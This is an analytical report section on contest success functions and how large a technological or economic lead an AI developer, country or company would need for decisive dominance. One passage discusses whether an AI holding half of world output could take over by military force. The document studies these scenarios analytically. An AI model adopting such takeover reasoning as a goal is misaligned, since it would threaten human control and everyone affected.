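Economists who study conflict use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's resources into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock, who studied lobbying for government favours, used a formula based on the ratio of the two sides' resources. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the result might depend on the difference instead. If the leader has strength C₁ and the follower C₂, the leader's chance of winning is

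Ratio form: p = C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

Difference form: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C₁ − C₂)))

The constants m and k set how much an advantage in strength matters. With both set to 1, strengths of 2 and 1 give the stronger side a 67% chance of winning in the ratio form and a 73% chance in the difference form. If both sides become ten times stronger, the ratio form still gives 67%, but the difference form gives over 99.9%.

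Even steady exponential growth makes a leader safer over time if a decisive lead depends on the absolute gap between the leader and its rivals, because that gap keeps growing. If it depends on the ratio between them instead, the leader gains nothing unless the ratio rises.

A high m also limits what the leader can gain from a larger lead. During the First World War, Frederick Lanchester wrote equations of battle in which the stronger side always wins, and Hirshleifer treats them as the ratio form with m at infinity. With m at 10, a side 1.5 times as strong as its rival already has a 98% chance of winning, so a takeoff that raised the ratio to 100 would hardly change the result.

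Neither the difference form nor the ratio form is convincing in every case. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, compares two soldiers fighting one with 1,001 fighting 1,000. The difference form gives the larger side the same chance of winning in both fights, which seems wrong. But the ratio form treats 2,000 against 1,000 the same as two against one, and many people would expect a two-to-one advantage to count for more in the larger battle.

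The difference form follows if luck adds or subtracts a fixed amount of strength, like a storm that sinks about ten ships whatever the size of the fleet. Such luck matters less as fleets grow. The ratio form follows if luck multiplies strength, like a bad general who wastes a fifth of any army. Growing both armies by the same proportion then doesn't change the odds. AI might often be closer to the second case, because a flaw in a model affects every copy of it.

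Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed, and the difference form to fit conflicts with hiding places, poor information and tired victors. Many real wars are of the second kind, and in them a side that commits nothing may still keep something. Hwang found no consensus on which form is better, and proposed a more general function that includes both as limiting cases.

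The choice between the difference form and the ratio form also depends on the scale we use to measure strength. Applying the difference form to the logarithm of strength gives exactly the ratio form, which is why a 400-point rating advantage in chess means the same odds at any level. For AI, nobody knows which scale corresponds to strength in a conflict. A seven-point lead on Epoch AI's index can mean a ratio of 1.8 or 1,100, depending on how capability is defined. With m at 1, the ratio form gives the leader a 64% chance of winning in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

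### When the follower only needs enough

Sometimes a follower only needs to reach a threshold, not match the leader. For example, if enough of a country's nuclear weapons could survive an attack to strike back, its enemy gains little from having twelve times as many weapons instead of twice as many.

The table applies all three rules to the two invented developers from the start of the report. Here m is 1, k is 0.1, and the follower is assumed to be safe once it reaches level 30.

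| | Start | Two years on | Four years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of leader and follower | 20 and 10 | 60 and 40 | 300 and 100 |
| Time lead | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Leader's chance of winning, ratio form | 67% | 60% | 75% |
| Leader's chance of winning, difference form | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| Is the follower past the threshold? | No | Yes | Yes |

Over the first two years, the leader's position worsens under the ratio form and improves under the difference form. If there is a threshold, the leader loses any chance to dominate, and its later growth doesn't restore that chance.

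If a lead becomes decisive at a threshold, the speed of takeoff can determine whether the follower is protected in time. Suppose the leader could dominate an unprotected rival once it reached capability level 100, and the follower, six months behind, would be safe once it reached level 50. If capability doubles every year, the follower is safe six months before the leader could act. If capability doubles every month, the leader reaches level 100 only a month after passing 50, so the follower is exposed for five months.

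That assumes the time lead stays at six months. If the follower immediately gets the same twelvefold speed-up, its lag shrinks to about two weeks, and the follower is safe before the leader reaches level 100.

The threshold might also rise, because the follower needs more weapons if better technology lets the leader find and destroy more of them. If the number it needs grows in proportion to the leader's capability, the follower's safety depends on the ratio after all.

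### How long a lead has to be

Kokotajlo tried to work out how long a time lead would have to be to be decisive by rating countries like chess players. On this scale, a 400-point advantage gives about a 90% chance of winning. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo concluded that on several occasions in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years before.

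For much of earlier history, a 30-year lead probably wasn't enough for dominance, because technology changed too slowly. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* therefore conjectures that the lead needed shrinks in proportion to how much technology speeds up. If a gradual AI takeoff is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough.

The ratio form gives the same result if the ratio needed for dominance stays fixed. Call that ratio R* and the growth rate of strength g. The time lead needed is then

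T* = ln R* / g

When m is 1, a side with a 400-point advantage is ten times as strong as its rival. If it took a 30-year lead to gain that advantage, strength was growing at about 8% a year. If strength grew ten times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage.

In the difference form, the lead time needed shrinks as capability grows, even without a speed-up. Suppose being 10 points ahead is decisive and capability doubles every year. A leader at level 20 needs a 12-month lead, but a leader at level 100 needs less than two months.

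Needing a smaller lead helps the leader only if its actual lead doesn't shrink just as fast. Suppose a country has a ten-year lead and needs a 30-year lead to dominate. If everybody's progress becomes ten times faster, it has a one-year lead and needs three, so it is no closer to dominance. The conjecture can therefore be true even though, as Kokotajlo later found, the original argument wrongly assumed that the time lead would last.

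Kokotajlo's original scenario also overstates one lead, equating six months midway through the takeoff with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times as fast, six months would equal 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years needed. Six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

The historical evidence is also weak because it consists of imagined battles. One reader objected that the German army of 1939 would have run out of fuel in 1910, since Europe couldn't yet produce enough for it. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used its industry. We can't determine from this exchange whether the lead needed was 15, 30 or 60 years.

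### Countries, companies and ideas

Christiano partly agreed with the conjecture. He thought a major power could plausibly pull ahead in technology and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. But he didn't think the argument worked for smaller groups such as companies.

An actor with fewer resources needs a longer lead, though perhaps not as much longer as the gap in resources suggests. Suppose strength is resources multiplied by technology, and an attacker needs to be ten times as strong as its opponents. A country with a tenth of its opponents' resources would need technology 100 times as good as theirs, and a company with a thousandth would need technology 10,000 times as good. If technology grows exponentially, the company needs a time lead only twice as long as the country's, because 10,000 is 100 squared.

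A lead twice as long could still be far out of reach, especially if the company's rivals are improving too. Kokotajlo replied that a small group can gain control of a large one, in which case the small group's own resources are a poor guide to how much power it could get.

A reader of Kokotajlo's review asked whether dominance should depend on a lead in ideas instead of a lead in time. Kokotajlo thought that might be a better model and called the existing one "a bit janky". Kokotajlo said that good evidence for the new model would be if the years needed for dominance had fallen as fast as the yearly output of ideas had risen, but had no data to test this.

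A lead measured in ideas seems to be a better guide than a lead measured in time to who would win on a given day. If two armies meet, it matters how good their weapons are, not how many months one side would need to copy the other's. To estimate the advantage in weapons from a time lead, we also have to know how fast the technology is improving.

A lead in ideas could mean either a difference or a ratio. In Kokotajlo's toy model, a leader that finds 10% of its new ideas itself doubles its numerical lead over its rival while its total number of ideas grows about a thousandfold. If it began with 10% more ideas than its rival, it ends with about 0.02% more, so measured as a ratio, it has lost nearly all its advantage. Counting ideas also treats a minor improvement and a breakthrough as equal.

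### When calendar time still matters

Even a huge advantage in AI may be useless if the leader can't act on it in time. Sytsma cites building times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip factories and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. At the short end of Kokotajlo's range, a decisive lead would last less than four months. The follower would have the same technology long before the leader could build a new data centre to use it.

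The leader might still finish first. Suppose it designs a machine that takes 12 months to build, and the follower reaches the same design two months later. If both build at the same speed, the leader has the machine to itself for two months. But if the follower has better factories that can build it in 10 months, they finish together. If the machine took only one month to build, the leader would have it before the follower had the design.

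Testing can use up a lead in the same way. If the leader tests a new system for three months before using it, a follower two months behind can skip the tests and use its own version first. If capability doubles every ten days, the leader would be about 64 times as capable as the follower, but the follower could still act first if its version is good enough for what it wants to do.

In Forethought's example of a company trying to outgrow the world, the company's physical capital has to double almost nine times before a rival catches up. If each doubling takes a year, the company needs a lead of more than eight years, however good its software is.

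Better AI might shorten construction delays by designing things that are easier to build, and some uses of AI need no construction at all. For example, a company can run a new model on the chips it already has, so a lead of a few days could matter. The lead's length in calendar time matters most when the leader has to build a lot before it can do anything decisive. In that case, research speeding up for both the leader and its rivals hurts the leader, because its lead gets shorter while the building time stays the same.

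### What the economic benchmarks measure

Writers on AI and economic power use several benchmarks for a very large lead. The table shows the chance of winning each would give in the ratio form with m = 1, if output translated directly into strength.

| Benchmark | Compared with | Chance of winning | What it is meant to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of world output | Everyone else together | 50% | Beyond this point, the leader could outgrow the rest even without trade |
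| 99% of world output | Everyone else together | 99% | Where the leader ends up if superexponential growth continues unchecked |
| Hundredfold income gap | One rival bloc | 99% | A gap that was already widening has become extreme |

Forethought uses the first benchmark to mark the start of a process and the second to mark its end, so a bloc with just over half of world output isn't yet dominant.

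A reader discussing Kokotajlo's review treated half of world output as an upper limit on the advantage an AI would need to take over the world. The reader argued that an AI with that much could probably win by ordinary military force, without unproven methods of persuasion or manipulation. Under the ratio form, this holds only if m is high. With 60% of world output, the leader's chance of winning is 60% when m is 1 and 98% when m is 10. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that might let somebody take over and find a separate measure for each.

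Sytsma uses the hundredfold gap to pick out the most severe cases, and says the exact cutoff isn't important. A fiftyfold cutoff would change the share of simulations that qualify by only about one percentage point. If both blocs spend 10% of their income on AI hardware, a leader with 100 times the follower's income spends as much in one year as the follower produces in ten.

A hundredfold gap may not give the leader 99% of world output. Sytsma's equations use income per head, so a leader with a quarter of the follower's population would have only 25 times its total output. Countries outside both blocs may also hold a share.

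All three benchmarks are ratios, so none of them shows how soon the follower could catch up. They also measure economies, not military strength. In Skaperdas (2011), economic resources produce military capacity, which then affects the chance of winning. Extra income may buy less and less capacity. If capacity grew only with the square root of income, a leader with 100 times the income would have ten times the capacity, and its chance of winning in the ratio form would be 91% instead of 99%.
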